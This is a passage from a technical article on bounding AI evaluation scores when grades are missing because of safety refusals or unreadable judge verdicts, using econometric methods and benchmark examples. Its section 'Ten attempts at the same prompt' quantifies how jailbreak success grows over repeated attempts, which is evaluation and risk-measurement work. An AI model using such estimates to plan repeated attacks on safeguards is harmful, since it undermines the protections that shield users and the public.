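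Bin means narrow the bounds on a quantile ratio much less, because a bin can have the right average while a particular answer in it is still at an edge. For the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median, the bounds go from [1, 2] to [1.18, 2].

Means for subject categories, such as coding and chemistry, are easy to use when bounding an average or a pass rate, because each category can be solved as a separate problem. They are harder to use for the Gini because the linear program from the previous section requires the ranking of the answers in advance, and a log doesn't show how a coding answer ranks against a chemistry answer in the same bin.

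### Ten attempts at the same prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt can understate the risk. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts, each with success probability *p*, as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

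Success probabilities differ across prompts, so averaging the formula over prompts generally gives a different result from applying it to the average probability. A reader who has only the average probability therefore needs bounds on the formula's average.

Suppose an evaluator reports only that every prompt's success probability is between 0 and 0.1. The target quantity is the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts at the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For one prompt this chance is

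*f*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to 0.651 at *p* = 0.1. Without further information, the average could be anywhere between those two values.

Suppose the evaluator also publishes the mean success probability, 0.02. The second derivative of *f* is −90(1 − *p*)⁸, which is negative, so *f* is concave and equal increases in *p* add less and less to it. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line joining any two of its points, and on or below any of its tangents.

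For the lower bound, join the ends of the curve. The line has height 6.51*p*, so *f*(*p*) is at least 6.51*p* for every prompt. Averaging over prompts replaces *p* with 0.02 and gives 0.130. For the upper bound, draw the tangent at 0.02:

*f*(*p*) ≤ *f*(0.02) + *f*′(0.02) × (*p* − 0.02)

The average of *p* − 0.02 is zero, which leaves *f*(0.02), or 0.183.

Both bounds are sharp. The average is 0.130 if a fifth of the prompts have a success probability of 0.1 and the rest never work, and it is 0.183 if every prompt has a success probability of 0.02. Adding a single published number cuts the width of the bounds from 0.651 to 0.053.

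The upper bound is also the exact probability of at least one success when each attempt uses a freshly drawn query. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this case from repeated attempts at one harmful query. With fresh draws, the probability depends only on the mean, and for ten attempts it is 0.183. An evaluator who applies the formula to the mean has calculated the risk for fresh draws, and has probably overstated the risk for repeated attempts at one query.

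The paper handles the variation between prompts by assuming that their success probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This gives a single estimate, but the mean alone doesn't determine it because the distribution has two parameters. Beta(1, 49) and Beta(0.1, 4.9) both have mean 0.02, but they give 0.169 and 0.111. The second can fall below the bound of 0.130 because a Beta distribution allows some prompts to have success probabilities above 0.1. If we drop the ceiling of 0.1 and keep only the mean, the lower bound falls to 0.02, the value when 2% of prompts always work and the others never do. The ceiling therefore needs as much justification as the mean.

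A known mean is also less useful when attackers make more attempts. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the bounds are 0.200 and 0.867, because the curve bends much further from the line joining its ends. All these figures assume independent attempts, so an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the upper bound.

### When a known mean changes nothing

The customer in the earlier example wanted to know what share of answers scored above 0.6. From the grades alone, we can tell that this share is between 0.30 and 0.60 for the 850 graded answers.

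Suppose the mean quality of the graded answers is known to be 0.44. The lowest mean that fits the grades is 0.425, with every answer at the bottom of its bin, so raising answers within their bins can add only 0.015 to the mean. Raising a share *x* of all graded answers from 0.5, the bottom of the third bin, to just above 0.6 adds about 0.1*x*. This share can therefore be at most 0.15, and the bounds become 0.30 and 0.45.

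If the mean is 0.55, the bounds stay at 0.30 and 0.60 because both shares are possible with that mean. The share can be 0.60 with any mean from 0.455 to 0.675, and it can be 0.30 with any mean from 0.425 to 0.63. Very high means narrow the bounds again. For example, a mean of 0.66 would put the share between 0.50 and 0.60.

Before building a larger calculation, an analyst can therefore quickly check whether a published total would tighten the existing bounds. For each end of the bounds, the analyst computes the lowest and highest totals compatible with it. If the published total falls within that range, that end does not move. Unfortunately, extreme totals help most, and most models will have ordinary ones.

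The 150 missing answers widen the bounds. Knowing that the graded answers have a mean of 0.44 lowers the upper bound on the share of all 1,000 answers scoring above 0.6 from 0.66 to 0.533, while the lower bound stays at 0.255.

### American incomes from 1929 to 1971

The best real example of using published totals comes from economics. Before the American government released individual records, it published tables showing how many families fell into each income bracket. Banks and colleagues used these tables for various years from 1929 to 1971 to bound the Gini coefficient of income.

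The tables became more detailed over time. The 1929 table had eight brackets and the shares of income going to five groups, ranging from the bottom 40% to the top 5%. Tables for selected years from 1935 to 1950 kept the eight brackets and gave the mean income of each of the five groups. A second government series, starting in 1944, had 13 brackets with subgroup means, and added several percentiles for 1955 to 1962. From 1964 it had 25 brackets and the mean of each.

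The early bounds are fairly wide, but they show that income inequality fell between 1929 and the mid-1940s. By the mid-1940s the highest possible Gini was below the lowest possible Gini for 1929, however incomes were spread within brackets. The bounds narrow considerably from 1964. Subgroup means were already available before then, so the finer brackets probably explain much of the narrowing.

The paper charts these bounds and reproduces the government's table for 1955, which lists the number of families (including people living alone) and their total income in each of 13 brackets. From this table, we can work out how much each kind of information contributes in that year, assuming that nobody had a negative income.

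| Information for 1955 | Lowest Gini | Highest Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in 13 brackets | 0.309 | Almost 1 |
| Counts in 13 brackets and the overall mean | 0.314 | 0.491 |
| Counts and means in 8 merged brackets | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Counts and means in 13 brackets | 0.393 | 0.399 |

The counts alone give no useful upper bound because the top bracket, $50,000 and over, has no ceiling. The overall mean of about $5,595 limits how much income that bracket can hold, and the bracket means limit it much more tightly. The 114,000 families in the top bracket averaged about $88,800, so they had only a small part of the nation's income, however unequally it was divided among them. An evaluator measuring an open-ended quantity, such as the cost of completing a task, could publish the mean of the top bin for the same reason.

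The eight-bracket version merges the two brackets between $5,000 and $7,500, and all those from $10,000 up. Splitting them again cuts the width from 0.022 to 0.007. Both versions include means, so this supports the guess that finer brackets mattered in 1964. Banks and colleagues found that the bounds on the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median narrowed far less than the Gini's as the tables improved, which is similar to the result for the graded answers.

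### Known rates for outcomes seldom recorded together

A developer might publish the pass rates of two models on the same tasks without saying which tasks each one passed. A company can then use the classical Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds to limit how often both would pass. If the two rates are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the share of tasks that both pass is at least *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two rates. If both rates are 0.5, that share could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

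*Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (Tabri, 2026) shows that incomplete records can narrow these bounds even if no record contains both outcomes. The result requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. In one example, each person either receives a treatment or doesn't, so only one of their two possible outcomes is observed. The same arithmetic applies to two AI models behind a router that sends each task to whichever model seems better suited to it.

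Suppose models A and B would each pass 500 of 1,000 tasks. The router sends 500 tasks to each model, and each passes 400 of the tasks it receives. A would therefore pass only 100 of the tasks that went to B, and B only 100 of those that went to A. So there are at most 200 tasks (20%) that both models would pass, 100 from each half. That means A would pass at least 300 tasks (30%) that B would fail, and B would pass at least 300 that A would fail. The company learns that the models complement each other, although it never saw both attempt the same task.

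In general, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the shares of all tasks that each model received and passed. The upper bound is

min(*a*₁, *q*₂ − *a*₂) + min(*q*₁ − *a*₁, *a*₂)

The differences *q*₁ − *a*₁ and *q*₂ − *a*₂ are what remains of each known rate after subtracting the recorded passes. In the example, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the router had assigned tasks by coin toss, each model would have passed half of its own tasks, and the bound would have returned to 0.5. The information here comes from the selective recording, which is usually a nuisance.

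With three or more outcomes, the same remainders limit how often all the outcomes can occur together. Tabri imagines a population in which a fifth of each of three generations is in the bottom fifth of incomes. A quarter of families have no recorded income. The other three quarters each have a record for a different single generation, and half of those recorded incomes are in the bottom fifth. The recorded cases account for 0.125 of each generation's 0.20, leaving 0.075. A family with one recorded low income needs two more to count as poor in all three generations. The three remainders add up to 0.225, so at most half of that, 0.1125, can be poor in all three. The marginal rates alone would allow 0.20.

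Another of Tabri's examples resembles a safety test with many criteria. Households must meet 20 conditions, and 84% of households meet each one. The survey has four modules of five questions. A different fifth of households completes each module, and the last fifth answers nothing. Every completed module shows exactly one failure. Only the households that answered nothing could meet all 20 conditions, so the upper bound on the share that meets them all falls from 0.84 to 0.20, while the lower bound stays at 0.

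These populations are invented, and large gains like these depend on the recorded cases being very different from the rest. The known rates and the records must also describe the same population. This is an obstacle for a router, because published pass rates usually come from a benchmark, while the router's log comes from customers.

### Totals that mislead

A wrong total can be worse than no total, because it narrows the bounds around the wrong values. Rounding is the easiest problem to fix. A mean published as 0.44 could be anywhere from 0.435 to 0.445, so the evaluator should enter it as two inequalities instead of one equation. In the example with a mark of 0.6, this moves the upper bound from 0.45 to 0.50. In the ten-attempt example, a mean published as 0.02 could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, and the bounds widen from [0.130, 0.183] to [0.098, 0.224]. Reporting one more decimal place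 would remove most of this extra width. A total estimated from a sample of tasks also has sampling error, which needs a separate allowance.

It is harder to notice when a total covers different tasks from the graded ones. Suppose a developer reports a mean of 0.44 for all 1,000 tasks and scored the 150 ungraded ones as 0. The mean of the 850 graded answers is 440/850, or about 0.518, which does not give the share scoring above 0.6. A reader who assumes that 0.44 describes the graded answers will report an upper bound of 0.45 when the share could be as high as 0.60. The same error can occur if the total includes a fallback's answers or comes from an earlier version of the model.

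Totals based on imputed grades are the most misleading. The bin midpoints for the 850 answers average 0.55, so a developer who had only the coarse grades could publish that mean, even though it adds no information to the grades. Entering it as a known total would still narrow the bounds on mean quality over all 1,000 tasks to 0.468 and 0.618, as if someone had measured the exact scores. The evaluator should find out how the developer calculated a total before using it, and leave it out if the calculation used midpoints or other imputed grades.

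If no set of scores satisfies every restriction, the feasible set is empty and linear programming software reports that the problem is infeasible. This proves that something is wrong with the bins, the grades or the totals. Suppose the developer in the example above had reported a mean of 0.40 over all 1,000 tasks, and a reader mistakenly applied it to the graded answers alone. Those answers must average at least 0.425, so the reader would discover the mistake. Likewise, a published overall pass rate of 0.35 for model A would contradict a router's log in which A had already passed 40% of all the tasks.

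Infeasibility alone doesn't show which totals conflict, so the evaluator can drop them one at a time to find out, or use the software to find the smallest change to the totals that would make them consistent. A very small change suggests rounding. For instance, two equal-sized groups of tasks with pass rates of 0.67 and 0.42 average 0.545, which a report might round to 0.55. Entering all three figures as exact equations leaves no solution, even though nobody has made an error.

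A nonempty feasible set proves much less. The mean of 0.44 that belonged to different tasks passed this check, and a mean computed from midpoints always will, since every midpoint is inside its bin. Extremely narrow bounds are also suspect. With a mean of 0.426, the share of graded answers above 0.6 would be between 0.30 and 0.31, but a mean only 0.002 lower would have been impossible. It would be wise to check where such a total came from before relying on the result.

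## Narrowing the bounds with assumptions about why grades are missing

In the 1,000-task example, the model's underlying capability is between 0.51 and 0.66, and all of that width comes from the 100 refusals and 50 unreadable verdicts. If *q* is the share of those 150 answers that would have passed, capability is 0.51 + 0.15*q*.

Worst-case bounds allow any *q* from 0 to 1. Few people would believe that all 150 answers would have failed, or that all would have passed, but ruling out the extremes takes an assumption about why the grades are missing. The simplest assumptions limit *q* directly:

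| Assumption about the 150 ungraded answers | Range for *q* | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| They would pass no more often than graded answers | 0 to 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Their pass rate is within 0.2 of the graded answers' | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| They would pass exactly as often as graded answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The order from weak to strong is only approximate, because the third row allows values above 0.60 that the second rules out. Other assumptions need extra data, such as a second run of the same tasks.

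### Ungraded answers that are no better than graded ones

The second row is an assumption called monotone selection. As before, *s* is the observed passes as a share of all tasks and *m* is the share with no grade, so the pass rate among graded answers is *s*/(1 − *m*). Monotone selection limits *q* to

0 ≤ *q* ≤ *s*/(1 − *m*)

Putting these limits into *s* + *qm* gives

*s* ≤ capability ≤ *s*/(1 − *m*)

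The upper bound is the score an evaluator gets by dropping the ungraded tasks. An evaluator who accepts monotone selection can keep publishing that score if they label it an upper bound. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper (2008) give sharp bounds of this kind for treatment effects and note that they also apply directly to missing outcomes.

Some of LatchBio's results for Fable 5.1 make the assumption plausible for refusals. The model refused every one of the company's long-horizon tasks. In genomics, it refused some tasks that required interpretation, such as assessing how a variant affects a patient's response to a drug, but not tasks that only required counting. Both kinds of refused task are probably harder than average, so they may well have had a lower pass rate.

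On the other hand, dangerous topics trigger safeguards whether or not the question is difficult, so a blocked question about a virus may have a textbook answer. LatchBio also found that 40% of refusals partway through a run came after the model had opened an .h5ad file, a format biologists use for single-cell data. A competent run may reach sensitive material sooner than a confused one, in which case safeguards would stop good runs more often than bad ones.

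Monotone selection is easier to defend for unreadable verdicts if they mostly occur on long, muddled answers. An evaluator who applies it only to the 50 answers with unreadable verdicts, and leaves the 100 refusals unrestricted, gets an upper bound of 0.51 + 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.64.

The assumption is riskier in a test of dangerous capability. If it is wrong, the evaluator reports an upper bound of 0.60 when the true rate could be as high as 0.66, and so understates the danger.

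### Limiting how different the ungraded answers can be

Another option is to let the ungraded answers be better or worse than the graded ones, but only by a limited amount. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, develop this approach for surveys of earnings. They assume that, in every group of people with the same recorded characteristics, the distributions of missing and observed outcomes are no more than some number *k* apart. They measure this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Setting *k* to 0 means assuming that outcomes are missing at random, while setting it to 1 does not restrict the missing outcomes at all.

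For pass/fail grades, the distance is the difference between two pass rates. If we compare all the ungraded answers with all the graded ones, capability is within *mk* of *s*/(1 − *m*), and the bounds never extend past the worst-case values *s* and *s* + *m*.

Kline and Santos also give a more intuitive interpretation of *k*, in which a fraction *k* of the missing outcomes could be anything and the rest resemble the observed ones. For the same *k*, this assumption is stricter than the distance version. If *k* is 0.2, for example, at least 80% of the ungraded answers pass at the graded answers' rate of 0.60, so *q* is between 0.48 and 0.68. Under the distance version, it is between 0.40 and 0.80.

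| *k* | Capability if the pass rates differ by at most *k* | Capability if at most a fraction *k* are unlike the graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.585 to 0.615 | 0.591 to 0.606 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.582 to 0.612 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 to 0.66 | 0.555 to 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.51 to 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.66 |

The value of *k* can't be determined from the log, and Kline and Santos don't require the researcher to know it. They report how large *k* must be before a conclusion fails, so readers can judge whether selection that strong is likely. They compare this to reporting a p-value instead of only whether a test rejects the null hypothesis.

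Suppose a developer claims that the model can pass more than 55% of the tasks. This is true unless *q* is 0.267 or lower, which is at least 0.33 below the graded answers' pass rate of 0.60. On the first interpretation, the claim therefore holds for any *k* below 0.33. On the second, it holds unless at least 56% of the ungraded answers are unlike the graded ones and would all fail. The weaker claim that the model can pass more than half the tasks needs no assumption, because the worst-case lower bound is 0.51.

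Kline and Santos applied the method to American census data in which about a quarter of the weekly earnings were missing. The finding that the financial return to schooling rose between 1980 and 1990 was fairly robust to departures from missing at random, except among the lowest earners for their level of education. Conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to even small departures.

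They could also check the assumption directly for an earlier survey, because tax records were available for people in the 1973 Current Population Survey. Among demographically similar people, those with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to lack valid survey answers, a pattern that monotone selection would have described poorly. The amount of selection also varied a lot between demographic groups, so an evaluator should be wary of using one *k* for both coding and biology.

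### Treating refusals as missing at random

If *k* is 0, the 150 ungraded answers would have passed at the same rate as the graded ones, and capability is exactly 0.60. A weaker assumption is that the two rates are equal within each topic.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, make the strongest version of the assumption for refusals. Their method is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. In one set of simulations, they treat grades missing because of safety refusals, slow connections or exceeded rate limits as missing completely at random, reasoning that these causes are all external to the model.

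If refusals had a cause external to the question, they would be about equally common on every topic. But Fable 5.1's refusals clustered in topics such as pathogen biology, and the refusals that Kashif and colleagues counted also depended on the prompt. Unlike an outage, which would have happened whatever the question was, a safety classifier's refusal depends on what the question says.

Qu and colleagues also simulate refusals by picking some questions at random and deleting every wrong answer to them, partly to imitate questions that trigger safety mechanisms. If the 150 missing grades in the example had arisen like this, they would all be failures and capability would be 0.51, compared with 0.60 if they were missing completely at random. The two simulations therefore correspond to the two ends of the monotone selection bounds. Qu and colleagues can use both because they are testing an algorithm's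 speed and accuracy, but someone reporting a capability score has to decide which is more realistic.

Item response models can correct for some kinds of selection. They estimate the difficulty of each question, so they can account for refused questions being unusually hard if enough other AI models answered them. But they can't correct for a safeguard that tends to stop runs that were about to succeed.

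Assuming that grades are missing at random within each topic is more credible, but it can't be used to estimate the pass rate on a topic that the model always refuses. Suppose the 100 refusals in the example make up the entire pathogen-biology topic. That topic then has no graded answers to compare them with, so the evaluator can apply the assumption only to the 50 unreadable verdicts. If 30 of those would have passed, capability is between 0.54 and 0.64.

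### Using a second harness as an instrument

An instrumental variable, in this setting, is something that affects how many grades are missing but is unrelated to how good the answers would have been. The evaluator computes worst-case bounds separately for each value of the instrument. If capability is the same for all of them, it must lie inside every set of bounds, and therefore in their intersection:

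largest *s*ᵥ ≤ capability ≤ smallest (*s*ᵥ + *m*ᵥ)

Here *v* labels the values of the instrument.

An agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands, is a possible instrument. On SpatialBench-Verified, a set of problems about gene activity in tissue, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested. Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity, so an evaluator can't assume that one harness always triggers more refusals.

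Suppose there were 1,000 runs in each harness, with LatchBio's refusal rates and these invented results for the rest:

| Harness | Refused | Passed | Failed | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 168 | 570 | 262 | 0.570 to 0.738 |
| Pi | 493 | 207 | 300 | 0.207 to 0.700 |
| Both | | | | 0.570 to 0.700 |

Claude Code gives the lower bound because it recorded more passes. Pi gives the upper bound because it recorded more failures, even though it answered far fewer tasks. This requires Pi's refusals to fall mostly on tasks that the model would have passed, which is unusual. If Pi had refused every task that Claude Code refused and many more, with the same results on the tasks both answered, it would have recorded fewer passes and fewer failures, and its bounds would not have narrowed the range.

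By the same reasoning, if a second harness in the original example recorded 380 failures on the same 1,000 tasks, capability could be at most 0.62, so the bounds would narrow from [0.51, 0.66] to [0.51, 0.62].

Combining the bounds fails if the harness also changes how well the model performs. Suppose the model's true capability on SpatialBench-Verified were 0.72 in Claude Code and 0.55 in Pi. Each number is inside the bounds for its own harness but outside the combined bounds of 0.570 to 0.700. The combined bounds look more precise than either original set, but they are wrong for both harnesses. If the original sets don't overlap, the evaluator learns that the harness affects performance, but an overlap doesn't show that it has no effect.

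Harnesses often affect performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company replaced the Terminus-2 harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1 because timeouts made the scores noisier. At one of the higher effort settings, Terminus-2 had 2.7 times as many timeouts as its replacement. An evaluator who wants to use a harness as an instrument should first compare the two harnesses on similar tasks that the model never refuses.

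If the harnesses pass this check and the evaluator has results for each task, the evaluator can combine them better by using the grade from one harness, Pi or Claude Code, when the model refused the task in the other. If each task would have the same result in both, only tasks refused in both remain ungraded, which is at most 16.8% of tasks and could be far fewer.

### Instruments that only give an order

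With Manski and Pepper's monotone instrumental variable, the evaluator assumes only that capability never falls as the instrument rises, not that it is the same for every value of the instrument. The lower bound at each value is then the highest worst-case lower bound at that value or below, and the upper bound is the lowest worst-case upper bound at that value or above.

Assuming that the model is at least as capable in the Claude Code harness as in the Pi harness does not narrow the bounds in the example above, because both of Claude Code's bounds are already higher than Pi's. Manski and Pepper show that a monotone instrument cannot narrow worst-case bounds that already rise with it.

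Task difficulty is a more promising choice. Suppose experts divide the 1,000 tasks into easier and harder halves before the model attempts them, and most of the missing grades are in the harder half.

| Tasks | Passed | Failed | Ungraded | Worst-case bounds | Bounds if the easier half has at least as high a pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier 500 | 300 | 190 | 10 | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
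| Harder 500 | 210 | 150 | 140 | 0.42 to 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| All 1,000 | 510 | 340 | 150 | 0.51 to 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The model can't pass more than 62% of the easier tasks, so it can't pass more than 62% of the harder ones either. This upper bound needs no assumption about why the model refused.

The assumption is credible if the difficulty ratings predict results for AI models as well as for people. Anthropic's results on BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, are encouraging. Mythos 5 scored 83.9% on problems that human experts solved and 46.1% on problems that they couldn't, and the three other Claude models in the comparison had larger gaps.

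A monotone instrument may not narrow the bounds much on its own. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper used men's scores on a military aptitude test as a monotone instrument for wages and found that it did little to narrow the bounds. They obtained fairly tight bounds only by adding two assumptions: that extra schooling never lowers a person's wage, and that if everyone had the same schooling, those who actually get more would earn on average at least as much as those who get less. In the difficulty example, adding monotone selection within each half lowers the upper bound from 0.62 to 0.598, barely below the 0.60 from monotone selection alone.

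### A second assessment of every task

Sometimes an evaluator has no grade for an answer but has other evidence of its quality, such as a partial transcript or another judge's opinion. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* shows how to use this evidence without assuming it is accurate. The paper's examples involve customer ratings. A language model can read a customer's conversation with customer service even if the customer never left a rating.

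The method needs an assessment of every answer, graded or not. Among answers of the same true quality, the assessment must be unrelated to whether the grade is missing. The paper calls such an assessment a weak shadow variable. It can be biased or very noisy, as long as this is equally true for graded and ungraded answers. Missing at random requires the graded and ungraded answers themselves to be alike, whereas this assumption requires only that the assessor treat them alike. Recorded data alone cannot confirm either assumption.

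To find the bounds, let *α*(*f*, *y*) be the share of all tasks with grade *y* and assessment *f*, and let *β*(*f*) be the share that have assessment *f* but no grade. The unknown *w*(*y*) is the number of ungraded answers of quality *y* for each graded one. The assumption implies

Σ *α*(*f*, *y*) *w*(*y*) = *β*(*f*) for every assessment *f*, with *w*(*y*) ≥ 0

where the sum is over the grades *y*. Two linear programs then find the smallest and largest pass rates that satisfy these equations. The pass rate is the sum of *α*(*y*)(1 + *w*(*y*)) over the passing grades, where *α*(*y*) is the share of all tasks with grade *y*.

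Suppose an assessor in the 1,000-task example labels every answer either "promising" or "unpromising", with these results:

| Answers | Number | Labelled promising | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 170 | 34 | 20% |
| Second quarter | 170 | 68 | 40% |
| Third quarter | 255 | 153 | 60% |
| Top quarter | 255 | 204 | 80% |
| Ungraded | 150 | 72 | 48% |

The assessor is not very accurate, since it labels 40% of the third quarter unpromising. Still, the 150 ungraded answers must be a mixture of the four quarters that produces 72 promising labels. The mixture with the most passes has 105 answers in the third quarter and 45 in the lowest, which gives 63 + 9 promising labels. The mixture with the fewest passes has 30 answers in the top quarter and 120 in the second, which gives 24 + 48. Capability is therefore between 0.54 and 0.615, so the assessment has halved the width of the worst-case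 bounds.

If the log had only pass/fail grades, the same labels would give a single value for capability. The assessor called 70% of passing answers and 30% of failing ones promising, so 45% of the ungraded answers must be passes, and capability is 0.5775. But this calculation assumes that the assessor labels graded and ungraded passes promising at the same rate. That assumption would probably be false if most of the ungraded passes were only just good enough to pass. Coarser grades appear to give a more precise answer here only because using them requires a stronger assumption.

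The paper also allows the assumption to be slightly wrong. For answers of the same quality, it lets the odds of a missing grade vary with the assessment by up to a chosen factor. Allowing the odds to differ by 10% from their average at each quality level widens the bounds in the example to about 0.526 and 0.628.

The paper tests the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, each with a human rating from 1 to 5. Language models imitating customers determined which ratings went missing. Without any assessment, the bounds on the average rating were 2.05 points apart, so about half the ratings were missing. An assessment by a language model reduced this gap by about 89%, to 0.23 points. The midpoints of the narrower bounds differed from the true average by a mean of 0.06 points. Simple yes/no questions about whether the system had resolved the problem worked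 best, with bounds 0.162 points apart on average.

Those results may not carry over to refusals. The missing ratings were simulated, and 91% of all the ratings were 3 or 4. Among conversations with the same rating, the simulated chance of leaving a rating varied with the assessment by less than 4.5 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the chance of a refusal by an AI safeguard varies as little.

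Refusals can also leave the assessor with only a fragment of an answer, while graded tasks give it a complete one. Its errors will then differ between the two groups, and the assumption will fail. An evaluator could show the assessor the same number of opening steps from every run, but this doesn't help when the safeguard blocks the request immediately, as LatchBio thinks happened to most of the refused biosecurity tasks. When a verdict is unreadable, the whole answer still exists, so a second judge is a natural choice of assessor, unless both judges fail on the same kind of answer.

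### Regrading a random sample

An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by finding out what some of the missing grades would have been. A person can replace an unreadable verdict just by reading the answer, but after a refusal someone has to rerun the task on the same model without the safeguard.

Suppose the evaluator picks 50 of the 150 ungraded tasks at random and manages to grade 40 of them, of which 16 pass. The other 10 still have no grade. The pass rate in the sample is between 16/50 and 26/50, or 0.32 and 0.52. Because the sample is random, the same range applies to all 150 tasks, apart from sampling error:

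0.51 + 0.15 × 0.32 = 0.558

0.51 + 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.588

The width falls from 0.15 to 0.03, which is the original missing share multiplied by the fifth of the sample that remains ungraded. The scores from counting ungraded answers as failures (0.51) and from dropping them (0.60) are now outside the bounds. But the sample has only 50 tasks, so sampling error is not small, and the bounds rule out these scores less firmly than they seem to.

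The bounds narrow mainly because the evaluator chose the 50 cases at random. If the evaluator had regraded the 50 easiest cases instead and gotten the same results, those results would not support any conclusion about the other 100. With 526 known passes and 110 missing grades, capability would be between 0.526 and 0.636.

It is also important to include the refusals, because all 100 of them would still leave the bounds 0.10 wide after evaluators read the 50 unreadable answers. Reading those answers is easier than getting access to a model without safeguards, which few outside evaluators have. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners.

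### What Mythos 5 reveals about Fable 5's refusals

Anthropic could run both versions, and its system card gives outsiders some evidence of how the model would have scored on the refused tasks. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, so the two should score nearly the same on tests where the safeguards rarely matter. They do on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, where Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, and on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, where both scored 85.0%.

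Refusals were much more common on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 refused in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials as the fallback. The combined score was 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone.

We can use these figures to bound the pass rate that the refused trials would have had without safeguards. As in the formula for blended scores, *a* is the share of trials that Fable 5 passed itself, *b* the share that the fallback passed, and *c* the share that Fable 5 refused but would otherwise have passed. If Mythos 5's score is what Fable 5 would have achieved without safeguards, then

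*a* + *b* = 0.843 and *a* + *c* = 0.880

Subtracting gives *c* = *b* + 0.037. Fable 5 completed 79.1% of the trials, so *a* is at most 0.791 and *b* is at least 0.052. That makes *c* at least 0.089, or 43% of the refused trials, so the model would have passed between 43% and 100% of them, ignoring sampling error. Counting them all as failures would badly understate what the model can do.

Whether monotone selection holds depends on how often Opus 4.8 passed the refused trials it took over. The assumption requires Mythos 5 to pass at most 88% of these trials, which means at most 70% of them passed after Opus 4.8 took over, well below its usual 82.7%. The assumption might be right, since the refused tasks could be harder or taking over halfway through could be a handicap. But if Opus 4.8 did as well as usual, Mythos 5 would have had to pass nearly all the refused trials, and monotone selection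 would be false. Anthropic doesn't report the pass rate for the refused trials separately. If it did, readers could calculate *c* exactly, again ignoring sampling error.

The evidence from GPQA is clearer, although it combines two testers' results. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the Diamond subset in Anthropic's tests, while Fable 5 scored 55.56% in Vals AI's tests when every refusal counted as a failure. If the questions and conditions were comparable, the 38.5-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused but would have answered correctly. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, so it refused at most 44.4% and would have been right on at least 87% of those it refused.

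The same figures limit Kline and Santos's *k*. Depending on how many questions Fable 5 refused, its accuracy on those questions could have been up to 13 points lower than on the others, or up to 10 points higher. So *k* is at most about 0.13 for GPQA, and assuming that grades were missing at random would have been a decent approximation. In the 1,000-task example, the same *k* would put capability between about 0.58 and 0.62. But GPQA is so easy for this model that its accuracy couldn't differ much between the refused questions and the others, and *k* could easily be larger on a harder benchmark.

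On ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block this task, so Anthropic reports no separate Fable 5 score. Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many attempts it had, compared with 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would have had almost no graded answers, so they couldn't have estimated Mythos 5's pass rate under any of the assumptions above.

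## Allowing for grades that are wrong

Every bound so far assumes that the recorded grades are correct. If an answer's grade is in the third quarter of the scale, the bounds allow only for a quality between 0.50 and 0.75. Molinari states this assumption formally for interval data as the condition that the true value lies in the recorded range with probability one. A judge that gives a high grade to a fluent but wrong answer violates the assumption. The bounds may then exclude the true value, even if the evaluator has handled missing grades carefully.

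Suppose 85 of the 850 graded answers in the 1,000-task example have the wrong grade, and nobody knows which ones. The bounds on mean quality were 0.361 and 0.724 when all grades were assumed correct. The new lower bound assumes the wrong grades are all in the top bin and counts those answers as 0 instead of 0.75. The new upper bound assumes they are all in the lowest bin and counts those answers as 1 instead of 0.25. Mean quality is now between 0.298 and 0.788. If each wrong grade is off by at most one bin, the bounds narrow to 0.340 and 0.745.

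*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) links the true and recorded categories through a table of error probabilities. An evaluator with a four-level rubric could use this table to rule out certain mistakes, such as putting a top answer in the lowest bin. Pass/fail grades allow only two mistakes, a false pass and a false fail, so they are easier to work with.

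### A limit on the share of wrong grades

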